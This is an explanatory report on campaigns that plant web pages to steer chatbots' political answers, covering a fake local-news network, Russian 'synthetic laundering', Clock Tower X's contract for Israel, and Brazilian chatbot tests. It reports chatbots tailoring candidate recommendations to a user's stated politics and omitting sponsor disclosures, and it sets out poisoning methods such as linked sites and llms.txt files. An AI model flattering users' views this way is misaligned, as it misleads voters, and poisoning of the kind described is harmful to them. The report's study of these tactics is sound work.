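The evidence that one operator ran the sites is fairly strong. Somebody set up the first 37 in one evening, they cited one another, and they shared a formula. Grouping sites this way is also close to VisionHeight's ordinary work. In one case study, the firm started from nine published technical traces of an attack on Polish energy infrastructure and connected them to a group of 38 machines. But grouping the sites does not identify their owner, whom neither VisionHeight nor Huo could name.

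The scale of the work also does little to narrow down who made the sites. At ordinary prices, 37 web addresses cost a few hundred dollars a year, and the text needed little skill or time. A national party could have done this, but so could a single supporter in one evening, or a marketing company that wanted to show clients what it could do.

Huo's finding that the sites boosted Democrats is the best clue to the operators' sympathies. The format doesn't indicate their politics, because both progressive and conservative funders have backed partisan local news sites, according to the Tow Center's *"Pink Slime": Partisan journalism and the future of local news*. The candidates may not have known about the sites, since anyone can publish praise of a politician without asking.

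Daniel considers the operators' identity and goals less important than how easily others, foreign or domestic, could repeat the operation. That is a reasonable view for an AI company, whose search system has to handle five sites posing as independent newspapers the same way whether their owner lives in Atlanta or Moscow. But the owner's identity matters a great deal to voters and prosecutors. American law bars foreign nationals from spending money to influence American elections, so publishing praise of Alder could be a crime if the operators are foreign, while the Constitution generally protects it if they are American, even if the disguise is dishonest.

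### How much of it was false?

A different network from the same campaign published a plainly false story. *Senate GOP's fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (Legum, 2026) examined The North Carolinian, a site that bills itself as "Independent Journalism for North Carolina". Its owner is known to be the Senate Leadership Fund, the Senate Republicans' super PAC (a political fundraising group). On 21 August the site connected the murder of a young North Carolina woman to the release of prisoners under Roy Cooper, the state's former Democratic governor. Legum pointed out that the killing took place in South Carolina and that the accused man was from that state and had been in prison there, which a fact-checker can verify with public records.

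The "stronger choice" sentence, which Johnson singled out as typical of VisionHeight's network, is an endorsement, so no such record could prove it true or false. Some pages may also have described what candidates had done or promised, and a fact-checker could test each of those statements. But nothing in the published evidence shows that the network consisted mainly of false claims about candidates.

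It is easier to judge what the sites implied about themselves. A reader of Peach State Bulletin would take it for a Georgia news outlet whose reporters or editors had looked at the race. That impression was false in substance, given how little the content resembled reporting, although somebody in Georgia could conceivably have written it. A reader who saw several sites agree would take them for separate outlets, which was false if VisionHeight is right that the sites formed one network.

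According to Emarat Al Youm, Semafor claims that partisan actors get AI platforms to repeat misleading information. This network fits that claim mainly because its sites were disguised as American local news.

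## Were there really thousands of such sites?

Thousands of misleading news sites exist, but nobody seems to have published a count showing thousands of AI-made sites that pose as American local news. Emarat Al Youm's translation names none of the firms behind the figure, so a reader can't trace it to anyone. Semafor's original may have linked to a source the translation left out, or a firm may have given Semafor a number it never published.

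VisionHeight is an unlikely source. Even if all 14 states the firm listed for Johnson had six sites each, the network would have had only 84 in mid-October. It would have needed to grow more than twentyfold in nine days to reach 2,000 by the time the translation appeared.

Several other published counts do run into the thousands, or close to it. Each is a count of something else.

### Web addresses with "election" or "vote" in them

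One of these counts comes from Check Point, a real cybersecurity firm. According to PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026), the firm found that about 1,300 domains (web addresses, such as example.com) registered in January 2026 contained the word "election" and about 2,957 contained "vote". Some may contain both words, so the two figures together cover at most 4,257 domains.

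If Semafor's "thousands" came from here, someone badly misunderstood the figure. Registering a domain only reserves a name, and many buyers never put anything on it. Those who do build a site may well be candidates. The most likely owner of an address like "votealder" is Alder's own campaign, and January of an election year is a natural time to buy one. Other buyers may be criminals who want to imitate an election office and collect voters' personal details. That fits the cyber threats in the PBS headline better than slanted local news does.

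Searching addresses for "election" or "vote" also returns irrelevant results, such as addresses containing "selection" or "devoted", unless somebody removes them by hand. It misses relevant sites too. Wolverine State Report, Peach State Bulletin and Tarheel State Report contain neither word, so Check Point's method would not have found them.

### AI content farms

The count that best fits the words "thousands" and "AI-made" comes from NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources and is not a cybersecurity firm. It had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" in 16 languages by March 2026, a date given in The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm*. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* lists three conditions for this label: AI wrote a significant share of the site's content, the site does not disclose this, and its layout suggests that people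 wrote the articles. Software from Pangram Labs flags likely sites, and NewsGuard's analysts check them to remove false positives.

*Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gave NewsGuard's total as 1,121 sites in November 2024, so the firm added about 118 a month over the next 16 months. By the end of that period, it was reporting 300 to 500 new sites a month. Some of the acceleration may come from the new software, which can find sites that analysts would have missed. If the pace held, the total would have been between 5,000 and 6,500 by October, though that is only an extrapolation.

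A journalist could truthfully write that researchers had found thousands of AI-made sites posing as news outlets. But NewsGuard's list doesn't support describing them as "American" or "local", because it includes sites in Tagalog, Czech and Indonesian, and NewsGuard's definition doesn't require a site to cover a particular place or have a political purpose. Some of these sites spread propaganda, but others exist to earn money from advertising.

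Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes a group of sites made to earn advertising money. DoubleVerify, which Axios calls a cybersecurity firm, found more than 200 sites that fraudsters had produced by repeatedly giving a language model the same templated instructions, which they had left exposed in the sites' code. The sites consisted of slideshows with eye-catching photographs, and the articles often made no sense, since the fraudsters wanted advertisers to pay for page views and didn't care whether anyone came back.

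Even a site that imitates a local newspaper may have nothing to do with elections. The public broadcaster WLRN (2026) reported on three supposed local outlets that shared source code and an overlapping list of "reporters". At least nine of these "reporters" shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud or conspiracy. The code contained links to a Philadelphia firm that manages its clients' reputations online. The sites were probably meant to make a search for one of those names show a harmless journalist ahead of the court case. This is also an attempt to influence what a machine returns, but for customers who wanted to hide their past rather than win an election.

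### Partisan local news before chatbots

The third group of counts covers fake local news sites with a political purpose, which existed before ChatGPT. The largest operator is Metric Media. According to The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up 'Fake News' Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters*, the company set up as many as 1,200 sites before the 2020 election that promoted conservative candidates and echoed Donald Trump's claims about rigged elections. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put Metric Media's extended network at more than 1,100 sites, which it called the vast majority of such sites. The two figures probably cover largely the same sites, so adding them together would count many sites twice.

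*Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, a computational study of the network, describes sites that published mostly neutral local content, with a small fraction of conservative political stories mixed in, often written by affiliates rather than independent reporters. The neutral content made the political stories more credible to people who had come across a site while looking for something else.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6m election boost from PACs* traced at least $1.6 million in payments from three political action committees (PACs) to Metric Media's network before the 2022 midterms. That is less than $1,500 for each of the network's 1,100 sites, and the money also paid for other services, including websites opposing particular politicians and an interactive web application about a single issue. The Tow Center found that the operation also distributed its material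 through social media advertisements and printed mailers.

Democrats' allies adopted the same format. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) found at least 51 sites linked to a company called Local Report. The sites had names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, and covered ten states with important elections in 2021 and 2022. They mixed short items about sports teams and local attractions with political news that favoured Democrats and attacked their opponents.

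The network that VisionHeight found in 2026 covers nine of Local Report's ten states, all but New Hampshire, and both average about five sites per state (51 sites in ten states). These similarities are weak evidence that the same people were behind both, because anyone who wants to influence American elections will pick roughly the same swing states, and five sites per state is an unremarkable number.

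Other pro-Democratic operators spent heavily on finding readers. *Just in time for the midterms* (Arvanitis and Sadeghi, 2022) described five sites that launched in April 2022 with articles on subjects like the best lakes to visit in Pennsylvania. The publisher also printed its articles and bought Facebook advertisements to reach a much larger audience. These operators left records. The New York Sun reported that a nonprofit called American Independent Media was incorporated in Washington five days before the sites came online, and that the paperwork listed a prominent Democratic election lawyer's firm.

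A site in Michigan called the Main Street Sentinel also targeted Facebook users, but it was cited in campaign mailers too. Columbia Journalism Review's *One super PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site* counted 69 citations of the Sentinel in 92 mailers from a group that works to elect Democrats to state legislatures. In the six other states where the group sent mailers, it relied mostly on ordinary sources such as campaign websites, local television stations and newspapers. So in 2022 a campaign group was already citing a fake newspaper to support persuasive text. Chatbots differ in that their search systems choose the sources automatically.

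The tactic is still in use on the right. In 2025, during a fight over California's congressional districts, Facebook users began to see advertisements from a site called the California Courier. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) noted that many of them resembled campaign commercials and led to articles attacking the state's Democrats, including the governor, Gavin Newsom, while few criticised Republicans.

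NewsGuard counted 1,265 partisan local sites in June 2024, and The Contrarian puts the 2026 figure at over 1,600. Metric Media accounts for around 1,100 of these, so all other operators together may have had fewer than 200 sites in 2024 and about 500 in 2026. These estimates are rough because they subtract one organisation's count from another's and assume that Metric Media's network stayed the same size. If they are close, the recent growth comes mainly from newer and smaller operators.

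The Contrarian compares the total with the 1,213 daily newspapers still operating in the United States and concludes that fake local outlets online outnumber real ones. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the comparison leaves out weekly papers, local broadcasters and genuine online-only outlets. It also counts a neglected template site with a town's name on it the same as a newspaper with a staff and subscribers.

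### When the reader is a crawler

All of these operators had to get their stories to people. Nitsan Daniel of VisionHeight told Johnson that operators no longer have to spend "time and effort on getting people to read the content" because they can put it into the AI that people already use.

The most obvious saving is on distribution. Metric Media's clients and the owners of the Main Street Sentinel paid for advertisements or postage as well as the sites. An operator who writes for chatbots needs only the sites and their text, both of which are cheap. The AI company in effect bears the cost of finding voters, since it has already attracted them for other reasons.

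The operator can also leave out the lakes and sports teams, since someone who reads only the chatbot's answer never sees the rest of the site. The number of pages can grow quickly too. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026) found that the Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days.

Having an audience was once the main test of whether such a site was worth the money. The Morning Mirror, a Democratic-linked site without bylines or a masthead, often copied text from candidates' own websites, and Columbia Journalism Review saw no sign of anyone paying attention to it on social media. That would have looked like a failure in 2022, but a site nobody visits can now influence voters if a chatbot finds it.

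The number of sites is a worse guide to their influence than it used to be. Metric Media wanted a site for each community because people look for news about the place where they live. But a chatbot can use a single site to answer questions about every race in the country. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide run by one man, turned up in 22% of ChatGPT's answers and 75% of Copilot's. Extra sites still help an operator who wants several apparently separate outlets to agree, but five can do that about as well as 500.

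The change also makes the sites harder to count. Journalists could notice the California Courier because its advertisements appeared in people's Facebook feeds. A site without advertisements or readers attracts no complaints, and researchers may find it only if they happen to ask a chatbot the right question. There may be many more networks like VisionHeight's than anyone has reported, but that possibility isn't evidence that there are thousands of sites.

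Researchers also can't identify these sites just by checking whether they allow AI crawlers. In the influence operation that Carl Miller describes, 98% of the pages examined let AI crawlers copy their text without limit. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that most misinformation sites are open to AI crawlers, and a site can be open without its owner ever having thought about chatbots. To show that somebody built a site for chatbots, researchers need further evidence, such as text that makes little sense to human readers, instructions left in the code or a statement from the owner.

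Chatbots may cite sites built for people more often than sites built for crawlers. An older site has had years to collect links and a search ranking, and its sports reports may lead software as well as readers to treat it as a real newspaper. In an audit described by Slashdot, NewsGuard asked chatbots questions based on what 12 partisan local sites had covered, and 48.2% of the answers cited at least one of those sites. The audit shows that chatbots use such sites, but not that the publishers planned it. The last column of the table below therefore records only whether there is evidence of intent, and a "no" doesn't mean that chatbots don't cite the sites.

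| What was counted | Number | Date | Source | Shown to target chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in VisionHeight's network, six states | 37 | October 2026 | VisionHeight, in Johnson | Probably, from the text and crawler settings |
| Pages in the same network, 14 states | 460 | October 2026 | VisionHeight, in Johnson | Probably, on the same evidence |
| New domains containing "election" | About 1,300 | January 2026 | Check Point, in PBS News | No |
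| New domains containing "vote" | About 2,957 | January 2026 | Check Point, in PBS News | No |
| AI content farms in all languages | 3,006 | March 2026 | NewsGuard | Not as a group |
| AI-made advertising sites in one operation | More than 200 | March 2026 | DoubleVerify, in Axios | No, built for advertising money |
| Metric Media's conservative local sites | Up to 1,200 | Before the 2020 election | The New York Sun | No, older than ChatGPT |
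| Local Report's pro-Democratic sites | At least 51 | October 2022 | Axios | No, older than ChatGPT |
| Partisan local sites of all kinds | 1,265 | June 2024 | NewsGuard, in The Contrarian | Not as a group |
| Partisan local sites of all kinds | Over 1,600 | 2026 | The Contrarian | Not as a group |

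## Who else writes websites to steer chatbots' political answers?

Nobody has found out who paid for the "stronger choice" sites, which, according to Huo, ChatGPT picked up and Google's products did not. Several other attempts to influence what chatbots tell people about politics have known sponsors, including a Russian organisation under sanctions, a foreign government that files paperwork in Washington, a former technology executive and political parties. In some of these cases the sponsor's name is public, but in a place where chatbot users are unlikely to look.

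### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

The Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group, runs the influence operation that Carl Miller describes, with its web of 437 links. Miller calls the foundation a sanctioned Russian operation with ties to Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group and died in 2023. It is separate from the pro-Russian Pravda network.

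In a study for the British think tank Demos, Miller and two colleagues tested how five leading models handled the foundation's material. Of 3,000 answers, 16.6% did what the operation wanted. Another 30.9% engaged with its claims without warning the user that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. These figures are high, but they apply only when a model is dealing with the foundation's claims, which few people will ever ask about. The 30.9% is also hard to interpret, because an answer could rebut a claim and still leave out the warning.

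The Demos researchers call the foundation's use of linked sites "synthetic laundering". Suppose the foundation accuses a minister of taking bribes. A second site in the same network reports the accusation, and a third cites the second. The third site's page may not mention the foundation, so a chatbot could still pick up the accusation there even if the AI company had blocked the foundation's own site. Miller argues that fact-checkers tend to miss this problem because they check an answer's claims rather than the sources the chatbot found.

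The foundation's pages also contain many statistics, invented chains of attribution and few hedges. Aggarwal and colleagues showed that quotations and citations can raise a page's share of an answer, and a model that reads only the page has little way to check whether they are real.

### Partisan outlets that pass as neutral ones

On 25 September, Politico Magazine published an audit by NewsGuard analysts of how chatbots use partisan local outlets. In that audit, 48.2% of answers cited at least one such site. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. That works out to 24 answers per chatbot, and the counts below are calculated from Novaknown's percentages.

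| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Each chatbot gave so few answers that one answer changes its percentage by about four points. ChatGPT probably cites these sites more often than Grok, but the ranking of the other chatbots could easily change if someone repeated the test.

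The result about labels is much less sensitive to chance. Of the 81 answers that cited one of the sites, only one identified the site as partisan. In 13 answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in the text, even if it listed other links afterwards.

Alaska's Senate race shows why readers need to know who owns a website. The Alaska Independent, whose web address dates from 30 May 2026, belongs to American Independent Media, a nonprofit whose paperwork The New York Sun had examined after an earlier set of pro-Democratic sites appeared. The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, identified both owners in August and said it had no connection to The Alaska Independent. If a chatbot cites The Alaska Independent by name alone, a voter will probably assume it is a newspaper.

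Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots favor one side. The two figures add up to exactly the overall rate of 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides. This is partly because the analysts based their questions on what particular sites had covered, which also makes the overall rate higher than an ordinary voter would encounter.

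NewsGuard also sells the label that the chatbots left out. According to Novaknown, NewsGuard's browser extension costs $4.95 a month and shows ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Repeating the audit would be fairly cheap for someone without a product to sell, and worth doing with questions written by voters.

### Clock Tower X

Researchers usually have to infer from a site's text or settings that it was built for chatbots, but Clock Tower X put that purpose in a contract. The firm belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, and it works for the Israeli government through a German subsidiary of the advertising group Havas. Responsible Statecraft reported that the first contract, worth $6 million, called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". This meant the firm would publish pages so that chatbots such as ChatGPT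 presented certain subjects the way Israel wanted.

The contract is public because the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a 1938 law, requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they publish.

The firm had at least 11 sites within weeks of the start of the war with Iran in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*. Econora covered economic cooperation between the United States and Israel, Justorium covered law, and Cognitura called itself a "research and education platform" on how radical groups recruit. Two more, Fact Signal and Feeding You Fiction, presented themselves as fact-checkers. Together the sites published hundreds of pages of articles in those weeks.

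Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About* put the readership of most of the sites at a few hundred people a month. The outlet concluded that the sites were never meant mainly for human readers.

Drop Site News also put the contract's value at $46.5 million, and the filings support that total. The first contract was for $6 million, and a later one was for another $6 million plus $3 million for advertising. In a June filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October 2026, totaling $31.5 million.

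It would be a mistake to treat the whole sum as the price of influencing chatbots. The June filing lists all seven payments as "Digital Advertising". The first contract also covered a good deal besides websites:

- At least 80% of the content was to be for young Americans, on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube.
- The firm had to reach a minimum of 50 million impressions (showings of its material) a month.
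- It was to place Israel's messages on Salem Media, a conservative Christian network where Parscale is also an executive.

The published contracts and payments don't show how much went to the sites. Running 11 blogs is cheap, so the chatbot work may account for only a small part of the money.

### What the disclosure notices achieved

Every Clock Tower X site has a notice at the bottom stating that the firm distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel". The U.S. Department of Justice's list of filings also shows that the firm submitted copies of its material at least 38 times between 29 May and 2 August 2026. Anyone who scrolled to the bottom of a site or searched the government's database could learn who was paying.

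A chatbot's user might not learn who paid for a site it cites. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026), which its publisher researched and drafted with help from Claude, describes a test in which Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered yes, and its top source was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. The answer did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for the site, although the notice was on the page.

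Retrieval may explain the omission, since the model often receives only the passages that best match the question. A legal notice in a footer matches almost no question, so the model may never have received it. But the question was close to the title of one of Allyvia's articles, "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel". If someone had asked about the costs of military cooperation, Perplexity might have retrieved different pages.

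Drop Site News found that Copilot cited Parscale's sites too. The Washington Examiner, testing some months earlier, could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. These results are compatible because the outlets tested different products at different times. Neither outlet reported how often chatbots cited the sites, so nobody can say how often Americans who ask about Israel get answers that draw on them. Parscale's team told Axios it was "seeing success" but declined to provide data.

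Drop Site News reported that the campaign was working, citing disinformation experts who had reviewed its chatbot tests and an analysis of training data. The sites are old enough to be in some models' training data. But a citation in Perplexity is evidence about web search and can't show that training on the sites has changed a model's answers about Israel.

The advertising agency Piro, another American subcontractor of Havas, ran the Hanover Institute, the supposed think tank that published 124 reports in nine days. According to Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, the reports came to more than 560,000 words. That is about 4,500 words each. The institute is not a legal entity, has no physical address and names no researchers. The institute defends the anonymity on its website, saying a finding "should stand or fall on its sources", but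 it does disclose its affiliation on a page about the institute.

Piro, which advertises a service called AI Story Optimization, also gave the site an llms.txt file, which offers language models an easy-to-process version of the content. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the essays as AI-written, but Gizmodo could not confirm this. Given the essays' length and how quickly they were produced, it would be surprising if people had written them unaided.

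Semafor lists Israel among the countries where partisan actors manipulated chatbots before a vote. In the case of Clock Tower X and the Hanover Institute, the Israeli government was the customer, the intended audience was American, and the subjects were Gaza, Iran and the US-Israeli alliance, so they are not evidence of partisan manipulation before an Israeli vote.

### The Ballot Brief

The Ballot Brief is a voter guide that Ben Torres Ezrick built largely with AI tools. Torres Ezrick used to be chief marketing officer of Rumble, a video platform popular with conservatives. Werdmuller, summarising a Washington Post article by Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul, says the guide was built to influence chatbots' answers about the election, and names no outside sponsor.

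The Ballot Brief did very well by that measure. In the Post's tests, 75% of Copilot's answers and 22% of ChatGPT's cited it. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

For a companion article, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, the same two reporters (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) had six chatbots list the races and candidates for addresses in every American county. They analysed more than 3,000 guides, about one per county, so each chatbot probably handled around a sixth of the counties. The Ballot Brief was among the top sources. The 22% and 75% figures may come from this test or from a separate one. If they come from this test, they reflect requests for a complete list of races, which a site with a page on every race matches unusually well. Chatbots might use other sources when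 asked about one candidate's housing policy.

Werdmuller's headline calls Torres Ezrick a "right-wing dude", but the text speaks only of a "potential rightward skew", which is closer to the evidence. The evidence of a slant is Torres Ezrick's last job. The mistakes that the Post found don't obviously favour either party:

- The site credited Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office.
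- It merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile.
- It gave several members of the House the wrong committee jobs.

A guide can also be slanted without containing an error, for example by listing a senator's votes on immigration but not on health care. To detect such a slant, someone would have to systematically compare the guide's profiles of Democrats and Republicans.

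Torres Ezrick told Schaul and Duncan that the site draws on official government sources and that users can enter an address to get a more complete list of candidates. "Accuracy is incredibly important to me," he said. A web page for a project also called The Ballot Brief, possibly an early version, describes the project as nonpartisan, contains no endorsements and refers voters to official election offices for confirmation.

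The Husted error went further than most of the planted material in this account, because Copilot used a site containing it and repeated it to the Post's reporters. But there is no sign that Torres Ezrick wanted anyone to believe it.

A smaller site had a similar effect by accident. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because it had found the mistake on myvotega.com, a largely AI-generated site that was still in testing. The site's owner, Kevin Cronin, was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it and told Schaul and Duncan, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." Because the reporters could find Cronin, they were able to get him to fix the error.

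### Parties that write for chatbots under their own names

Some organisations openly try to get chatbots to find their own pages. Interest groups and their advisers treat this as routine work. In *AI in Advocacy*, a set of slides from McGuireWoods Consulting, Canter (2026) asks what a chatbot says about "your client's project, your industry, or your legislation". According to the slides, people click on a search result 8% of the time when Google shows an AI summary and 15% of the time when it doesn't, so an organisation that relied on visitors to its website now needs to get its case into the summary. Miller counts more than 50 companies worldwide that offer generative engine optimisation.

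XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, an article from a Polish news site, describes the two European parties that have become the standard examples of how this might work in politics. In Spain, researchers at the Open University of Catalonia put more than 1,200 queries to the most popular chatbots. They based the questions, such as whom to vote for if you are worried about unemployment, on concerns voters had raised in the state polling agency's surveys. The centre-left PSOE, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez's party, led the recommendations on every platform and in every language tested. ChatGPT and Grok tended to name a party outright, while Gemini and Copilot tended towards neutral answers.

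XYZ attributes PSOE's lead to its websites, which have long question-and-answer sections and tables that rival parties' sites mostly lack. That is plausible, given how much a close match between page and question matters, but another of the study's findings fits this explanation badly. The conservative Partido Popular appeared in the answers more often than any other party, although the chatbots explicitly recommended it in fewer than 30% of cases. Well-organised pages should mainly help a party to appear. PSOE did best at a later stage, when the model compared the parties, and the model's own political leanings or the choice of questions may matter more there. An experiment could test this by giving the Partido Popular's policies the same layout and asking the same questions again to see whether the recommendations change, but XYZ doesn't mention one.

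The British example is weaker. According to XYZ, Nigel Farage's party, Reform UK, appeared in 88% of the AI summaries in Google Search thanks to a mass of comments it had published online. XYZ doesn't identify the study behind the figure or the questions that produced the summaries. Reform was the biggest winner of that year's local elections, so summaries of British politics would almost certainly have mentioned it even without the comments. The figure also doesn't measure success, because a party can appear in an answer that criticises it, as the Spanish results show.

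In Poland, which holds elections in 2027, analysts at Res Futura found that three smaller parties, Razem, Konfederacja and Polska 2050, had the websites best suited to language models. The large parties did poorly, partly because they stored their programmes in outdated formats. A well-suited website may matter less than the parties hope. Jakub Szymik, who heads a Polish foundation that monitors digital democracy, told XYZ that preliminary studies suggest Wikipedia is chatbots' main source on politicians, at least in the United States.

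### Where does campaigning end?

There is a good case for letting anyone write for chatbots. Campaigns have long adapted their material for reporters with press releases and for search engines with keywords. Pages that set out a party's policies as questions and answers also help human readers, and no rule could separate writing clearly for people from writing clearly for software. If a party refuses on principle to write for chatbots, they will answer from what others have published, which in a little-covered race could come from a network like VisionHeight's.

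Parscale makes a version of this argument. In his reply to the Washington Examiner, he called it "ethical and critical" to ensure that search and AI systems have accurate information, because they now shape what the public understands. He also denied that the Examiner had "uncovered" anything, since his firm had disclosed all of it. Craig Holman, who studies lobbying at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that this was not normal lobbying and that he had never heard of any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. But Canter's slides suggest that domestic lobbyists were already thinking along similar lines, so novelty is a poor reason to object.

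Hidden sponsorship is a better one. People discount what an advocate tells them, but only if they know it comes from an advocate. A Spanish voter who reads on PSOE's website that PSOE has the best plan for jobs knows how much weight to give the claim. The same claim from a chatbot sounds like the conclusion of someone who has compared the plans, so the sponsor benefits from trust it hasn't earned. In a survey by researchers at the London School of Economics, which XYZ also describes, more than 75% of respondents in Britain considered AI-generated information neutral.

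Defenders of anonymous speech can argue that Americans should be as free to put up an unsigned web page as to hand out an unsigned leaflet. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the Constitution under the name "Publius", and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But readers can see that a leaflet is unsigned, whereas a site called Peach State Bulletin gives them a false idea of who is speaking. Clock Tower X also gave a single client eleven names, whereas Hamilton, Madison and Jay shared one.

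Clock Tower X is the hardest case, because the firm met its legal duty and readers of the chatbots' answers still didn't learn who was paying. The 1938 law was written on the assumption that readers see the whole document, but the firm was writing for software that passes on extracts. Parscale could fairly blame Perplexity, which fetched a page with a disclosure notice and left the notice out. But the firm's job was to influence those answers, and it could just as easily have named its client within the claim itself, by writing "The Israeli government argues that military cooperation benefits the United States."

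One way to judge such cases is to ask whether the pages would still serve their purpose if every answer named the sponsor.

| Pages | What the chatbot would have to add | Would the pages still serve their purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| PSOE's website | This is the party's own account | Yes, voters expect a party to praise its policies |
| The Ballot Brief | A former Rumble executive built this guide with AI | Yes, if the guide is accurate |
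| Allyvia | The Israeli government pays for this site | In part, as the official Israeli view |
| The Alaska Navigator | A group aligned with the Republicans runs this site | In part, as a campaign leaflet |
| Foundation to Battle Injustice | This is a Russian influence operation under sanctions | Hardly |

The sites in VisionHeight's research are missing from the table because nobody could write the label.

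This test covers deception but not accuracy. The Ballot Brief passes it but still gave voters false information about Husted, and an anonymous site could in principle be right about everything. The test is also little help in judging volume, which is the difficulty with Reform UK's comments. A thousand supporters posting one comment each is ordinary campaigning, but one office posting a thousand under invented names is doing what the Foundation to Battle Injustice does with websites. XYZ's account doesn't establish which happened, and Google's software may have been no better able to distinguish them when it summarized the comments.

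## What happened in Brazil?

There is good evidence that chatbots misled Brazilian voters in 2026, but none of it shows that anyone planted web pages to make them do so. Semafor's wording puts Brazil among the countries where partisan actors manipulated chatbots. The Brazilian researchers who tested chatbots during the campaign mostly studied other questions, such as whether the answers were true and whether they favoured a candidate, so their results can't rule out planted pages either.

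A voter may not be able to tell a manipulated answer from one that is wrong or one that recommends a candidate. Researchers can detect errors and recommendations from the answer's text. Manipulation is harder to establish because they have to find the page behind the answer, learn why somebody published it, and show that the chatbot would have answered differently without it.

### Ekō's test of four chatbots

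Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, published its study *Artificial Hallucinations in Brazil* in August. Its researchers invented three Brazilian voters, one right-wing, one progressive and one with no stated preferences. Between 24 June and 1 July, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI the same 25 questions about voting rules, candidates, conspiracy theories and election news. They checked the answers against electoral law, court decisions, official information and press reports (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*).

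If the researchers asked all 25 questions once for each of the three voters, each chatbot gave 75 answers, making 300 in all. But the error rates Lopes gives are all multiples of 4%, which fits scores out of 25. Ekō may have marked each chatbot once per question instead of once per answer, so the table shows both possibilities.

| Chatbot | Partly or wholly wrong | If scored on 25 questions | If scored on 75 answers |
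|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 24% | 6 | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 12% | 3 | 9 |
| Grok | 12% | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini | 8% | 2 | 6 |
| All four | 14% | 14 of 100 | 42 of 300 |

If the scores are out of 25, a single question separates Gemini from ChatGPT and Grok, and only Meta AI's result stands out. The rates also depend on which questions were asked. Few voters ask a chatbot about several conspiracy theories in one sitting, so an ordinary user might see fewer errors.

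*Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região, quotes two of Meta AI's mistakes. One was the claim that former president Jair Bolsonaro was not in prison and had no final conviction. Brazil's Supreme Court had convicted him in September 2025 over an attempted coup. The claim would have been correct a year before the test, so the model most likely relied on old training data and didn't search the web, or searched and found old pages.

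The other mistake is harder to explain. The researchers asked about the relationship between Flávio Bolsonaro, a presidential candidate and the former president's son, and the banker Daniel Vorcaro. Meta AI replied that a congressional inquiry into organised crime had "confirmed the payments". The inquiry had closed months before the relationship became public, so it could not have confirmed them. A model can make this kind of mistake on its own by combining two unrelated news stories. But an opponent of Flávio Bolsonaro would also have had a reason to plant the claim, so this answer's sources would be the most worth tracing.

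### Recommendations that follow the voter

Ekō's researchers also got chatbots to recommend candidates. According to Diário da Região, the recommendations matched the invented voter's politics in most cases. Grok told the conservative to vote for Flávio Bolsonaro, adding that a vote for President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made no sense given the profile. It told the progressive to vote for Lula.

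This behaviour is common among language models. Agência FAPESP, the news service of a research funder in São Paulo, described a study of 21 models, published in *Scientific Reports* in May. All 21 shifted their answers towards the user's stated politics, some much more than others. When the user stated none, every model except Grok 4.1 fell to the left of the midpoint on the researchers' scale, a few only just.

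This helps to distinguish a recommendation from manipulation. A planted page favours the same candidate whoever is asking, so a successful campaign should move the answers for all three of Ekō's voters in the same direction. Grok's answers moved in opposite directions, which suggests that it was matching the user's politics. The answers to the voter with no stated preferences are a better place to look for signs of planted material, since the model has no political opinion to match. But a lean towards one side in those answers could still come from training, as the results for the 21 models show.

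### What the electoral court banned

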